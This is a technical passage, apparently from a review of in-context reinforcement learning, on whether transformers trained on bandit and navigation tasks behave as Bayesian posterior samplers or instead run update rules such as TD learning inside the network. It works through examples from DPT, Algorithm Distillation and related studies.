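(In the opening example, such an action would be useless even to a Bayes-optimal agent. A pull of B reveals just as much and earns 0.3 on average.)

A network trained on optimal-action labels has this limitation too. The expert who supplies the labels already knows the task and doesn't need to gather information, so the revealing action never appears as a label and the network learns to give it probability zero. The network can still use the information if another player has taken the revealing action and the result is in the context. The posterior then puts all its probability on the correct task, and the network chooses the right arm immediately.

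Training on reward does not have this limitation. Wang and colleagues trained a network on a bandit with an informative arm, in episodes of only five pulls, and it learned to pull that arm. It needed no demonstrations, because giving up one pull to identify the best arm increased total reward.

### Copying another learner

Networks can also learn from records of another algorithm's learning. Laskin and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, Algorithm Distillation, in 2022. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on each training task and records every episode, from the poor early ones to the competent late ones. A transformer then learns to predict the next action from a stretch of that record. In a new task, the trained transformer predicts each action from the record of its own attempts, and it improves over time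 because performance improves over the course of the training records.

The log-loss argument applies here as well, but the hidden variable is now the policy that produced the record. If k stands for that policy and h for the visible history, the best predictor is

M(a|h) = Σ_k P(k|h) π_k(a|h).

Suppose half the records in the opening example come from a learner that always pulls A, and half from one that tries B in the first round and then sticks with the better arm. A network trained on these records tries B first with probability one half, which neither a posterior sampler nor a Bayes-optimal agent would do. If the network pulls A first, its context fits only the first learner, so it pulls A for the rest of the game.

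When the network learns from a single source algorithm and sees its full history, the sum has one term and the network copies the algorithm, including its mistakes. Its performance then depends on how good that algorithm is. Duan and colleagues trained a network on the choices of the Gittins player, and it came close to Bayes-optimal play without being trained on reward.

A network trained to imitate a learning algorithm can learn faster than that algorithm if it is trained to predict actions from later in the algorithm's learning history. In their own version of Algorithm Distillation, Lee and colleagues trained the network to predict the action that the source algorithm would take many episodes later. In a small navigation task, a gap of 100 episodes worked better than one of 10 or 50. But when the context contained only random actions, the distilled network did worse than DPT. Lee and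 colleagues explain that it had learned to produce a policy somewhat better than the one in its context, whereas DPT had learned to predict the best action regardless of the context.

### Why an agent's own actions are not evidence

Another approach is to train a network on records of experts at work and let it continue them. Suppose an expert in the opening example knows in advance whether B is good, and so pulls B from the start in 30 per cent of tasks and A in the rest. A network that learns to predict these records perfectly will give B a probability of 0.3 in the first round, as a posterior sampler would.

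When the network acts on its own predictions, it samples A first in 70 per cent of games. In every record that begins with A, the expert knew that B was worthless. The network has learned this regularity, which holds for experts, and wrongly applies it to its own choice. Its probability that B is good drops from 0.3 to zero, although sampling A gives no information about B, and it never tries B. B is the better arm in three tenths of these games, so the network settles on the wrong arm in 21 per cent of all games.

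The mistake is easy to locate in Bayes' rule. After someone takes action a and receives reward r, the posterior is

P(τ|a, r) ∝ P(τ) × π_τ(a) × P(r|a, τ),

where π_τ(a) is the probability that this person would choose a in task τ. If the person knows the task, the middle factor is real evidence. If the agent chose a itself, without knowing the task, the factor is the same for every τ and has to be left out. The agent may learn from what its action produced, and from nothing else about the action.

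Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call such errors self-delusions. In causal terms, they say an agent must treat its own past actions as interventions and everything it observes as ordinary evidence. Their bandit has five arms, one of which pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best arm but chooses it only 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent.

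An expert's pull of arm 3 raises the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other given arm, by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull pays nothing, that result lowers the odds by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3. An agent that mistakes its own pull for an expert's therefore doubles its odds on arm 3 after a pull that paid nothing.

Ortega and colleagues ran three games of 20 rounds in which the agent counted its own actions as evidence, and three in which it did not. In two of the games where it counted them, the agent spent most of its pulls on a wrong arm. In one of these, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although only five pulls were rewarded. In the three games where it did not count its actions, the agent tried more arms and was mostly pulling the best one by the end. Six games are too few to measure the effect, but the factor of 6 against 3 makes the result unsurprising.

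DPT avoids the problem because it separates the actions in the context from the action in the label. Lee and colleagues require the context to be compliant, meaning that the choice of each action can depend on the task only through what the context already contains. Random play and Thompson sampling are both compliant. Under this condition, the factor π_τ(a) is the same for all tasks and cancels out of the posterior. They prove that any two compliant ways of collecting contexts therefore lead to the same ideal network, provided they can produce the same contexts.

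Lee and colleagues also list the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO as a compliant source. That is correct if the context includes everything the algorithm has learned from. But a part of the record from late in training may show an agent walking straight to a goal it found a thousand episodes earlier. If the context leaves out those earlier episodes, the agent's actions reveal where the goal is without any reward. The same applies to Algorithm Distillation when the network sees only part of a record.

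They also deliberately broke the condition by training a second version of DPT on contexts with extra pulls of the optimal arm, in varying proportions, so that an arm's popularity became evidence of its quality. Tested offline on new records with a similar bias, this version outperformed the original and behaved much like an algorithm that penalizes arms with few pulls. The penalty was appropriate because someone who knew the best arm had made those records. The same network would have problems online, where the context would fill with its own pulls instead.

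DPT treats its own actions as an expert's only in the modification behind Theorem 1. After the agent in the corridor steps left, it acts as if the goal were certain to be on the left. This is useful here because it keeps the agent to one guess for a whole episode. When the episode ends, the experience goes into the context D, where actions don't count as evidence, so the agent's beliefs depend only on what it found.

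Networks trained on reward don't have the problem either, because their contexts contain their own actions and the consequences from the beginning. For networks trained on an expert's choices, Ortega and colleagues recommend "counterfactual teaching", in which the network takes an action and the expert then reveals what the right action would have been. The loss depends on the probability the network had given to the expert's action, but the network's own action enters the context.

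This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the network does. There is no general solution using only a file of old records. If the network's action differs from the one in the record, the rest of the record no longer applies. Switching to a record that begins with the network's action doesn't help, because the expert in that record may have chosen the action for reasons specific to a different task. A larger file has the same bias. In practice, the bias does little damage if the observations soon make the task clear, or if the expert had no information that the network lacks.

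### When nobody can supply the best action

DPT needs a large supply of optimal actions as training labels, but in many problems these actions are unknown. For a navigation task where the agent has to find an unmarked goal in a grid of 100 squares, Lee and colleagues instead trained a separate PPO agent on each of 80 training tasks and used its actions as labels. The resulting network performed about as well as one trained on the true optimal actions. This method requires access to the training tasks and the resources to solve each one separately.

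*In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from unlabelled records of mediocre behaviour. Plain imitation of these records produces a mediocre agent. The paper's method, the Decision Importance Transformer, still imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. An action's advantage A is the expected future reward after taking it, minus the expected future reward from following the recorded policy in the same state. The action's weight in the log-loss is exp(A/η), where η is a number the designers choose.

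For a known task, the policy that minimises the weighted loss is proportional to

(recorded probability of a) × exp(A(a)/η).

In the opening example, if B is the good arm and the records contain each arm half the time, the average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are +0.2 for B and −0.2 for A. The new policy pulls B 60 per cent of the time with η = 1, which Dong and colleagues used throughout, and 98 per cent of the time with η = 0.1. A smaller η moves the policy further from the records, which helps if the records are poor but makes the result more sensitive to errors in the estimated advantages.

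When the task is hidden, the network averages over tasks as DPT does, but the weights distort the average by giving tasks in which the choice of arm makes a larger difference more influence than their probability warrants. The result is only loosely related to posterior sampling. In the example, before any pull, a network trained on the weighted loss with exact advantages would try B 43 per cent of the time at η = 1 and 14 per cent at η = 0.1, while a posterior sampler would try it 30 per cent of the time.

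The advantages are unknown, and there may be only a few records from each task, with no labels showing which task each record came from. Dong and colleagues therefore train two more transformers to estimate the advantages in context. One predicts future reward from the current state, and the other uses both the state and the action. Both learn from the records of all tasks at once.

On bandits, the new method did slightly worse than DPT, as expected, since DPT had the labels. In the navigation task, the average return in the records was less than 30 per cent of an optimal agent's. When played online, the new method started below DPT and Algorithm Distillation, then overtook both. The same network trained without the weights did poorly. On a task where a simulated robot hand has to reach a target, DPT stayed clearly ahead of the new method.

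To make the navigation records, Dong and colleagues had the recorded agent take the optimal action with some fixed probability at each step and a random action otherwise. Taking the optimal action requires knowing where the goal is, so these records are not compliant, and their actions give evidence about the task that the network's own actions will not. The good online results suggest that this did little harm in a room where reaching the goal gives a reward and removes all doubt about the goal's location, but it could matter more where rewards are noisy. Dong and colleagues also say that the recorded behaviour has to be reasonably good, and consider it very unlikely that a network could learn near-optimal actions from purely random records.

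## Testing whether trained networks are Bayesian agents

The derivations so far describe networks that reach the lowest possible loss, which real networks don't reach. To measure how close a real network comes to the Bayesian solution, researchers need tasks simple enough that they can compute that solution exactly. Mikulik and colleagues made this comparison for fourteen tasks.

### Fourteen tasks with computable solutions

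Ten of the tasks involve only prediction. In each episode, the procedure draws a hidden parameter and generates 20 observations from it, and the network predicts each one before seeing it. The observations are coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from an exponential or normal distribution. Some tasks use the same kind of observation with different priors. In one, the coin's chance of heads is uniform between 0 and 1, and in another it averages one in six. The other four tasks are two-armed bandits with 20 pulls. Two have rewards of 0 or 1, and two have normally distributed rewards. In all four, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5 per cent.

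Mikulik and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks on each task. For prediction, they measured the distance between a network and the exact Bayesian predictor by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, summed over the 20 steps and averaged over 500 episodes. If the Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of 0.667 and the network gives it 0.70, that step adds about 0.003. This measure doesn't work for bandits because several policies can be optimal. For example, before the first pull of two identical arms, either choice is optimal. For bandits, they instead measured the difference in average total reward between the network and a player who uses Gittins indices.

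On both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents. The prediction result is stronger evidence, because the distance is zero only if every probability is right, whereas two bandit players can earn the same reward by making different choices. The bandit benchmark is also not exactly optimal, because Gittins indices ignore how many pulls remain. At this discount rate, rewards after the twentieth pull carry 36 per cent of the total weight in an endless game, so a Gittins player may explore too much near the end of a 20-pull game. The loss is probably small, but matching this player's reward does not show that a network is Bayes-optimal.

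Mikulik and colleagues also tracked how the networks changed during training. The ten runs for each task started from different random weights and at first behaved differently, then all moved towards the Bayesian solution. Mikulik and colleagues conclude that this solution is a fixed point of training, so a network that reaches it stays there. They observed only that training led there in every run on these fairly easy tasks. The networks also kept working when episodes lasted 30 steps, although the training loss did not guarantee this.

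Networks without recurrent memory, which saw only the last few steps, performed much worse. The Bayesian account predicts this, since a short window can't hold the sufficient statistics. Extending the window to the length of the episode restored almost all of the performance on some tasks, but on others the networks levelled off below the recurrent ones, so access to the full record was not enough to match them.

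### Mapping one agent's states onto the other's

Similar behaviour leaves open whether the network tracks the same statistics internally. To test this, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a map φ from N's states to M's states that meets two conditions:

- If both machines receive the same inputs, φ always turns N's current state into M's current state.
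- Each state of N produces the same outputs as the state of M that φ assigns to it.

Suppose one machine predicts coin tosses by storing the full list of past tosses, and another stores only the counts of heads and tails. The map from each list to its counts meets both conditions, so the counting machine simulates the list machine. No map works in the opposite direction. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both put the counting machine in state (1, 1), but they put the list machine in two different states, and φ can assign only one of them to (1, 1). The machines make identical predictions, so this failure shows only that the list machine stores more than it needs.

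A trained network's states are vectors of up to 512 numbers, so the test is approximate. Mikulik and colleagues fed the same inputs to both agents and reduced the network's state to the directions in which it varied most, keeping as many directions as the Bayesian agent has statistics (two to four). They then trained a small separate network as φ on 500 episodes and evaluated it on 500 others. The state error is the mean squared difference between mapped and actual states. For the output error, they inserted the mapped state into the other agent and measured how much the output changed.

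Both errors were low when φ mapped the network's states to the Bayesian agent's, so the Bayesian agent simulates the network well. When φ mapped states in the other direction, the outputs were clearly wrong on some tasks. Mikulik and colleagues believe the network's statistics are sufficient but not minimal. This fits Ortega and colleagues' warning that a network may keep separate states for histories it could have merged.

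The method may also contribute to the asymmetry. To insert a Bayesian state into the network, the researchers set the values along the two to four main directions and replaced the values along all the others with their averages. The main directions account for 88 to 97 per cent of the variation in the trained networks' states. If the output depends on the remaining variation, it will change even when φ is accurate.

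On the bandit tasks, untrained networks with random weights often had state errors as low as those of trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network maps almost every history to a different memory state, and a flexible φ can learn to read the counts from those states. Recovering the counts from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to track them. The test also needs the output error, which measures whether the network acts on its states as a Bayesian agent would.

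### The same test on harder tasks

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, applied the simulation test to six kinds of task, including bandits whose payout probabilities change over time. On the bandits, recurrent networks trained on reward earned close to the optimal reward, but the state error was again large when φ mapped the Bayesian agent's beliefs to the network's recurrent states. Untrained recurrent layers again had a low state error when φ mapped their states to the Bayesian agent's beliefs.

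They compared these networks with a second kind, in which one part learns to predict the next observation and reward, and another learns to choose actions from the first part's output. The reward signal trains only the part that chooses actions. The second kind's internal states matched the Bayesian beliefs considerably better. This makes sense, because accurate prediction depends directly on the posterior, while reward depends on it only through the actions it leads to. But Kuo and colleagues also added a penalty to the loss for keeping extra information. Removing it worsened the match on most tasks, so some of the improvement comes from the penalty.

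In two of the tasks, training on reward can also fail to produce Bayes-optimal behaviour. In the Tiger problem, one of two doors hides a treasure worth 10 and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for a noisy clue, with a penalty of 1. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is at least 91 per cent sure that it hides the treasure. When the tiger moved between doors and the clues were unreliable, only the networks trained to predict came close to the optimal reward.

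The other task is a bandit in which one of ten arms pays 5 and the rest pay 1. An eleventh arm pays little, but its payout encodes the number of the good arm, so a payout of 0.3 means arm 3. Networks trained only on reward learned to pull the eleventh arm first, but did not use the information consistently. Wang and colleagues' network had learned to use an informative arm in a similar task. So training on reward can produce Bayes-optimal behaviour of this kind, but does not do so reliably.

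Kuo and colleagues argue that better internal states also help on new tasks. They trained both kinds of network on the moving-tiger version of Tiger with clues that were right 70 per cent of the time, then tested them with clues that were right 80 per cent of the time. The average reward was −15.9 for networks trained to predict and −25.6 for those trained only on reward. But the reward-only networks had also done worse at 70 per cent, so this comparison can't separate the effect of their internal states from the effect of a worse policy.

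### Five arms and 500 pulls

The first evidence on transformers trained on optimal actions came from Lee and colleagues, who found that DPT's regret over 500 pulls matched Thompson sampling's on 200 new five-armed bandits from the training distribution. When DPT instead had to choose an arm using a fixed record of random pulls, it again did about as well as Thompson sampling, and clearly better than an algorithm that picks the arm with the highest average reward. That algorithm often chooses an arm that was lucky in a few pulls.

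The Thompson sampler in this comparison was approximate because it assumed a normal prior, while the arms' mean rewards were uniform between 0 and 1. The two distributions had the same mean and variance, but an exact posterior sampler would still make slightly different choices. A small gap between DPT and this baseline therefore would not have counted against the theory, and a close match doesn't prove it.

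### Two properties of every posterior sampler

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, examine the choice probabilities directly. They count a network as a posterior sampler if, for some prior and some fixed rule for acting in a known task, its choice probabilities are the average of that rule over the posterior. The prior doesn't have to match the training tasks, and the rule doesn't have to be optimal. They prove that every such sampler has two properties.

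One property is that contexts with equal statistics must lead to equal choice probabilities. For a bandit with a known noise level, the statistics are the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm. Chen and colleagues changed contexts in two ways that preserve these numbers. *Sort* puts the pulls in ascending order of reward. *Replace* gives every pull of an arm that arm's average reward plus random noise between −1 and 1, shifted so that the arm's total stays the same. (For rewards of 0 or 1, only Sort is possible.)

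The other property is that the choice probabilities must not drift, on average, when the sampler extends the context with its own predictions. This is because an agent that expects its belief to move in a certain direction should already have moved it. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and Falck and colleagues had earlier used the same idea to test language models.

For example, in the two-armed bandit with two successes and a failure on arm A, the probability that the untried arm B is better is 0.40. If the player now pulls A, a success has probability 0.6 and lowers this probability to 1/3, while a failure raises it to 1/2. The average is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.40. If the player pulls B instead, success and failure are equally likely. A success raises the probability to 0.6 and a failure lowers it to 0.2, so the average is again 0.40.

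DPT predicts only actions, so it can't generate the rewards that the drift test requires. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two variants with a reward head, an extra output that predicts rewards. DPT' learns to predict the optimal action and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling.

They tested the networks on Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits with five arms, and on linear bandits, where the rewards of ten arms all depend on the same two hidden numbers. For each test of equal statistics, they drew 5,000 tasks with one context each, measured how much changing the context changed each arm's probability, and tested whether the average change was zero. They repeated this for several context lengths, and for contexts collected either by the network or by another policy. All 168 tests across the three networks rejected the null hypothesis at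 the 5 per cent level, many with p-values below 10^−100.

The drift tests used 5,000 continuations that the network generated from one fixed context. All 80 tests of DPT' and 78 of the 80 tests of GDPT rejected the null hypothesis. The two exceptions were tests on Bernoulli bandits with contexts that GDPT had collected itself, one with 50 pulls extended by 100 (p = 0.099) and one with 100 pulls extended by 400 (p = 0.094).

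### How large the violations are

A p-value of 10^−100 doesn't mean that the violation is large, because with enough samples any nonzero difference becomes significant. Chen and colleagues tabulate only p-values for these tests, but one can work backwards from them to a standardised effect size. Their test statistic is

T² = N × Z̄ᵀ S⁻¹ Z̄,

where N is the number of contexts, Z̄ the average change in the choice probabilities and S the covariance matrix of those changes. Dividing T² by N and taking the square root gives the average change measured in standard deviations, for the combination of arms where this ratio is greatest. With five arms and 5,000 contexts, the test rejects when this number exceeds 0.044, or less than a twentieth of a standard deviation.

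The observed shifts for DPT are well above that threshold:

| Bandit | Change to the context | Smallest shift (standard deviations) | Largest shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Sort | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian | Replace | 0.46 | above 0.52 |
| Bernoulli | Sort | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Linear | Sort | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Linear | Replace | 0.08 | 0.22 |

These effects are moderate, and the p-values are extreme because the sample is large. In a five-armed bandit, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations gives a T² of 450 with 5,000 contexts. With 100 contexts, T² would be 9, just below the 9.5 needed to reject the null hypothesis.

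The standardised shift still doesn't show how many percentage points the probabilities moved. If the change in an arm's probability has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across contexts, a shift of 0.3 is an average change of 0.6 points, which would hardly matter. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the average change is 6 points. The average change in percentage points is more useful than the p-value for judging how good an approximation DPT is.

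### Contexts that training hardly ever produces

The altered contexts are also extremely unusual. If a random policy makes 50 pulls with continuous rewards, the chance that the rewards come in ascending order is about 1 in 3 × 10^64. In a Bernoulli bandit with 25 successes in 50 pulls, sorting puts all the failures first, and about 1 in 10^14 orderings has that pattern.

Replace has a similar problem. The noise in the Gaussian bandits has a standard deviation of 0.3, while the replaced rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.58. If an arm has been pulled 100 times, the probability that ordinary noise would spread its rewards that widely is below 10^−29.

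An exact posterior sampler would pass these tests, because Bayes' rule applies to improbable contexts too. But errors on such rare contexts have almost no effect on a network's training loss. The rejections show that the networks don't implement exact posterior sampling everywhere, but they are much weaker evidence about how the networks behave on contexts they would normally encounter.

Chen and colleagues chose such changes because their test is whether the *average* signed difference is zero. In a record of random pulls, every ordering is equally likely, so the average difference after a random shuffle is zero by symmetry, even for a network that is very sensitive to order. One could avoid this problem by shuffling ordinary contexts and averaging the absolute change in each probability. This would test the network on realistic contexts and give the result in percentage points.

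Some of the sensitivity to order may also come from the architecture. Lee and colleagues shuffled their bandit contexts in training and gave DPT no information about each pull's position, because order doesn't matter in these tasks. Chen and colleagues used a transformer with learned position codes, so their Sort results may not apply to the original DPT.

To check whether order explains all the violations, they removed the position codes from DPT and DPT', let every pull attend to every other, and put the pulls in a standard order before averaging the network's outputs over them. Sorting then made no difference, as the design guarantees, but every Replace test on Gaussian bandits still rejected. This shows that the networks respond to the spread of an arm's rewards, which a Bayesian agent that knows the noise level would ignore. A possible reason is that the network averages a curved function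 of each reward instead of the reward itself. This would work well at the training noise level, but a wider spread would shift the average.

### A drift test that an exact Bayesian would fail

The drift test requires the network to generate rewards from its own posterior predictive distribution. Chen and colleagues state that both variants do this by design, but DPT' doesn't, because its training label is the reward of the optimal arm. The best possible reward head therefore predicts the reward an arm would give *if it were the best arm*, which is higher than the expected reward of an arm that may not be the best.

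In the two-armed example, suppose DPT' has learned its training distribution perfectly, so that it picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A's expected reward rises from 0.6 to 0.667 given that A is the better arm, and B's rises from 0.5 to 0.75 given that B is. The table shows what happens to the probability that B is better when the network generates one more pull with these inflated rewards.

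| Arm drawn | Probability of drawing it | Average belief in B with correct rewards | Average belief in B with DPT' rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.389 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.500 |
| Either | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.433 |

The belief in B drifts from 0.40 to 0.433 after one generated pull, even though the action probabilities exactly match those of a posterior sampler. (If the reward head doesn't condition on which arm was drawn, the belief drifts to 0.422.) So neither the 80 rejections for DPT' nor the drift tests on its order-invariant version are evidence against the Bayesian account.

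GDPT can avoid this problem because it learns from the rewards of arms that Thompson sampling pulled. But its reward head has to predict the reward of the arm that the network has just drawn. If the network draws the action and the reward independently, the reward comes from a mixture of the two arms' reward distributions, and even a perfectly trained GDPT would drift, from 0.40 to 0.414 in the example. If GDPT uses the Gaussian reward head that Chen and colleagues describe, it also can't match the Bernoulli bandits, because a Gaussian can't reproduce rewards that are always 0 or 1.

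GDPT's drift varies widely. For the Bernoulli context of 50 pulls that GDPT had collected itself, the five p-values lie between 0.013 and 0.099, corresponding to a drift of only 0.04 to 0.05 standard deviations. In the same setting, DPT' drifted by more than 0.52. But GDPT also failed clearly on many longer contexts, with p-values below 10^−100 for Bernoulli contexts of 300 pulls or more. These failures deserve more weight than those of DPT', though errors in the reward head could produce them even if the action probabilities were right. Each failure also concerns a single starting context, so the 5,000 continuations measure the drift there precisely but give little information about other contexts.

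### What matching regret establishes

In the Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed Thompson sampling's, but GDPT failed both tests. Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that good decisions alone don't imply posterior sampling. That conclusion doesn't depend on their p-values.

Regret counts a deviation only in proportion to the expected reward it loses. If two arms have mean rewards of 0.70 and 0.69, pulling the worse one a hundred times adds only 1 to the regret. Late in a long game, most good algorithms pull the best arm nearly all the time, so those pulls add little to the difference in their regret. Even large differences in early choices can have little effect. For example, UCB always pulls an untried arm next, while a posterior sampler may not, yet the two had similar regret on Lee and colleagues' bandits.

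Matching Thompson sampling's regret rules out some alternatives. A network that ignored its context, or that settled on the first arm to give a good reward, would do visibly worse. So the result shows that DPT uses the evidence in its context and explores about as effectively as a good bandit algorithm on tasks from its training distribution. That may be all a user needs if the distribution stays the same. But the result doesn't show which rule the network follows, which matters for tasks outside that distribution.

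## Bayesian inference or a learning algorithm run inside the network

A network could match Thompson sampling's regret without tracking a posterior. It might instead apply a general update rule to the rewards in its context, as an ordinary reinforcement learning program does to the rewards it collects. On this rival view, the network runs a learning algorithm in its forward pass, the computation that turns its input into its output.

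### Temporal-difference learning

The best-known rule of this kind in reinforcement learning is temporal-difference (TD) learning. It estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, discounted by γ per step. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the rule changes the estimate V(s) as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

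The expression in brackets is the TD error. It compares the old estimate with a better-informed one, made up of the reward and the estimate for the next state. The step size α sets how much of the error the rule corrects.

Suppose an agent walks from a first room to a second room and then to an exit. The first move earns nothing and the second earns 1. All estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

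| Walk | Move | TD error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First room to second room | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | First room: 0 |
| 1 | Second room to exit | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Second room: 0.5 |
| 2 | First room to second room | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | First room: 0.225 |
| 2 | Second room to exit | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Second room: 0.75 |

In the second walk, the estimate for the first room rises although leaving that room has never earned anything, because the room it leads to now has a higher estimate. Further walks bring the estimates towards the true values, 0.9 and 1. The rule doesn't use a list of possible tasks or any probabilities, so it works just as well in a building that its designer never considered. A bandit has no next state, so the rule moves an arm's estimate towards the latest reward.

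### What a transformer can represent

One kind of evidence for the rival view is proof that a transformer can run such an algorithm at all. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues gave a proof for gradient descent, the method that normally adjusts a network's weights during training. Suppose the context contains N pairs (x_i, y_i), and the task is to predict y for a new x with a linear rule y = w·x. One step of gradient descent on the squared error is

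w ← w + (η/N) Σ (y_i − w·x_i) x_i,

where η is the step size. If w starts at zero, the prediction for x after one step is

(η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x).

An attention layer computes sums of this form. It compares x with every item in the context and adds up the items' contents, weighted by their similarity to x. The match is exact for linear attention, which omits the softmax function that usually rescales the weights. Each further layer can take another step. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, the first step gives w = 1 and the second gives w = 1.5, while the correct value is 2. For x = 3, a one-layer network of this kind predicts 3 and a two-layer network predicts 4.5. The correct answer is 6.

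Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024; not the group that trained recurrent networks on bandits in 2016) extended the idea to TD learning in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Each item in the input contains a description of a state, a discounted description of the next state, and the reward. They proved that, with suitable weights, each layer of a linear transformer performs one TD update averaged over the whole context, so a 15-layer network makes 15 passes over the context. In their demonstration with 15 layers, the average error of the value estimates over 300 randomly generated tasks fell as the context grew.

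Neither construction chooses actions, but Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) proved in *Transformers as Decision Makers* that transformers can approximate complete decision-making algorithms. These include LinUCB and Thompson sampling for linear bandits, and UCB-VI, a version of UCB for Markov decision processes. For LinUCB, their transformer uses a fast form of gradient descent to estimate how the rewards depend on the arms' features. For Thompson sampling, it also computes the square root of a matrix.

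In all these proofs, people chose the weights. A sufficiently large network can approximate almost any function, so it isn't very surprising that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Wang and colleagues make this objection to Lin, Bai and Mei's construction, which they consider too complicated, and they see no evidence that training produces it. The construction also can't show which of the two views is right, because it covers both Thompson sampling, which samples from a posterior, and LinUCB, which doesn't.

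Lin and colleagues separately prove that a transformer trained on an expert's actions learns to imitate the expert's average choice given the visible history, with an error that depends on the size of the model class and on how much the expert's behaviour differs from the recorded behaviour. The theorem covers both training on optimal actions, as Lee and colleagues do, and training to copy a learning algorithm. It describes which choices a well-trained network makes but not how the network computes them.

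### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression tasks with ten inputs and ten noiseless examples. They drew new coefficients for every sequence, so the network never saw the same task twice. After training, its predictions were almost the same as those of one gradient step with the best step size. The learned weights also matched the hand-built ones, apart from rescalings that don't change the output. The agreement held when the researchers scaled the inputs outside the training range.

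This is strong evidence, but only about a very restricted network. Ten noiseless examples almost always determine ten coefficients exactly, so a Bayesian predictor would make no error on the next example. A single gradient step makes errors, and a single linear layer can't do much better. The trained layer was therefore not a Bayesian predictor, and the update rule describes its errors as well as its accurate predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in full transformers.

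Wang and colleagues used a three-layer linear transformer whose layers shared weights. They trained it on 4,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem in which an agent moves along a line of states. The training signal depended only on the value estimates, and every weight was free to change. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned weight matrices closely matched the TD construction. The same architecture could also have represented the residual gradient method, a related algorithm that usually performs worse, but training didn't produce it.

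In-context TD learning still depended on the task distribution. It did not appear when the chain's transition probabilities or the descriptions of its states were the same in every task. Something similar would be expected under the Bayesian account, because what never varies in training does not have to be inferred from the context. The network's algorithm can be identified as TD learning from the match between the weights, but not from improvement on new tasks alone, since a Bayesian predictor with a broad prior improves on new tasks too.

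Wang and colleagues also partly explain why training finds these weights. They prove for a one-layer network that once the weights have a certain form, training on average keeps them in that form, and that some weights of this form implement TD learning. They do not prove that training reaches this form. A one-layer network also makes only one update, and its value estimates start at zero, so the term for the next state drops out. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the part of the rule that spread value from the second room to the first.

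Language models are much harder to interpret than linear transformers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for temporal difference (TD) errors in Llama 3 70B, a model trained to predict text. The model played a game in which its first choice led to one of two states without reward and its second choice earned a reward. It played 100 games of 30 episodes, and the researchers chose for it at random in the first seven episodes of each game. The model often learned the best pair of choices, but the 8B version performed at about chance level.

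Demircan and colleagues fitted three models to the 70B model's choices. Q-learning, which applies the TD rule to the value of each action in each state, fit best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better), compared with 2,864 for a version that uses only immediate rewards and 5,745 for a model that repeats frequent choices. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few active features. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learning model. Setting this feature to zero made the language model play worse and less like a Q-learner.

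In a second experiment, the language model predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid. Turning off four features whose correlation with the TD error was at least 0.75 made the model's predictions clearly worse, while turning off the four least correlated features in the same layers had very little effect.

The interventions show that the model uses something like a prediction error, but they do not show that it runs Q-learning instead of Bayesian inference, because Demircan and colleagues did not fit a Bayesian learner for comparison. An unexpected reward also changes a Bayesian learner's beliefs, so a feature that tracked those changes would correlate with the TD error too. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the feature's variation, so much of the rest could reflect other signals.

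### One procedure under two descriptions

The two views answer different questions. Bayes' rule determines which prediction is right for a given prior and context, while an update rule is a sequence of steps for producing a prediction. A procedure can fit both descriptions, and the coin with a uniform prior is an exact example. Its posterior mean after n tosses with h heads is m = (h + 1)/(n + 2). If x is 1 when the next toss is a head and 0 when it is a tail, a little algebra gives

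new m = m + (x − m)/(n + 3).

This is a running average that starts at 1/2 and moves by a shrinking fraction of each error. A programmer could write this rule without knowing Bayesian inference, and it would still compute the exact posterior mean at every step.

The rule's starting value and step sizes encode the prior. If most coins were nearly fair, with a Beta(10, 10) prior, the average would still start at 1/2 but move by 1/(n + 21) of each error, and the first head would raise it to 0.524 instead of 2/3. Training can therefore give a network a prior by tuning the step sizes of an update rule, without the network explicitly representing the possible coins. Similarly, repeated gradient steps with a suitable penalty on large coefficients lead to the ridge regression solution. This is the exact posterior mean for a linear task if the coefficients and the noise are normally distributed.

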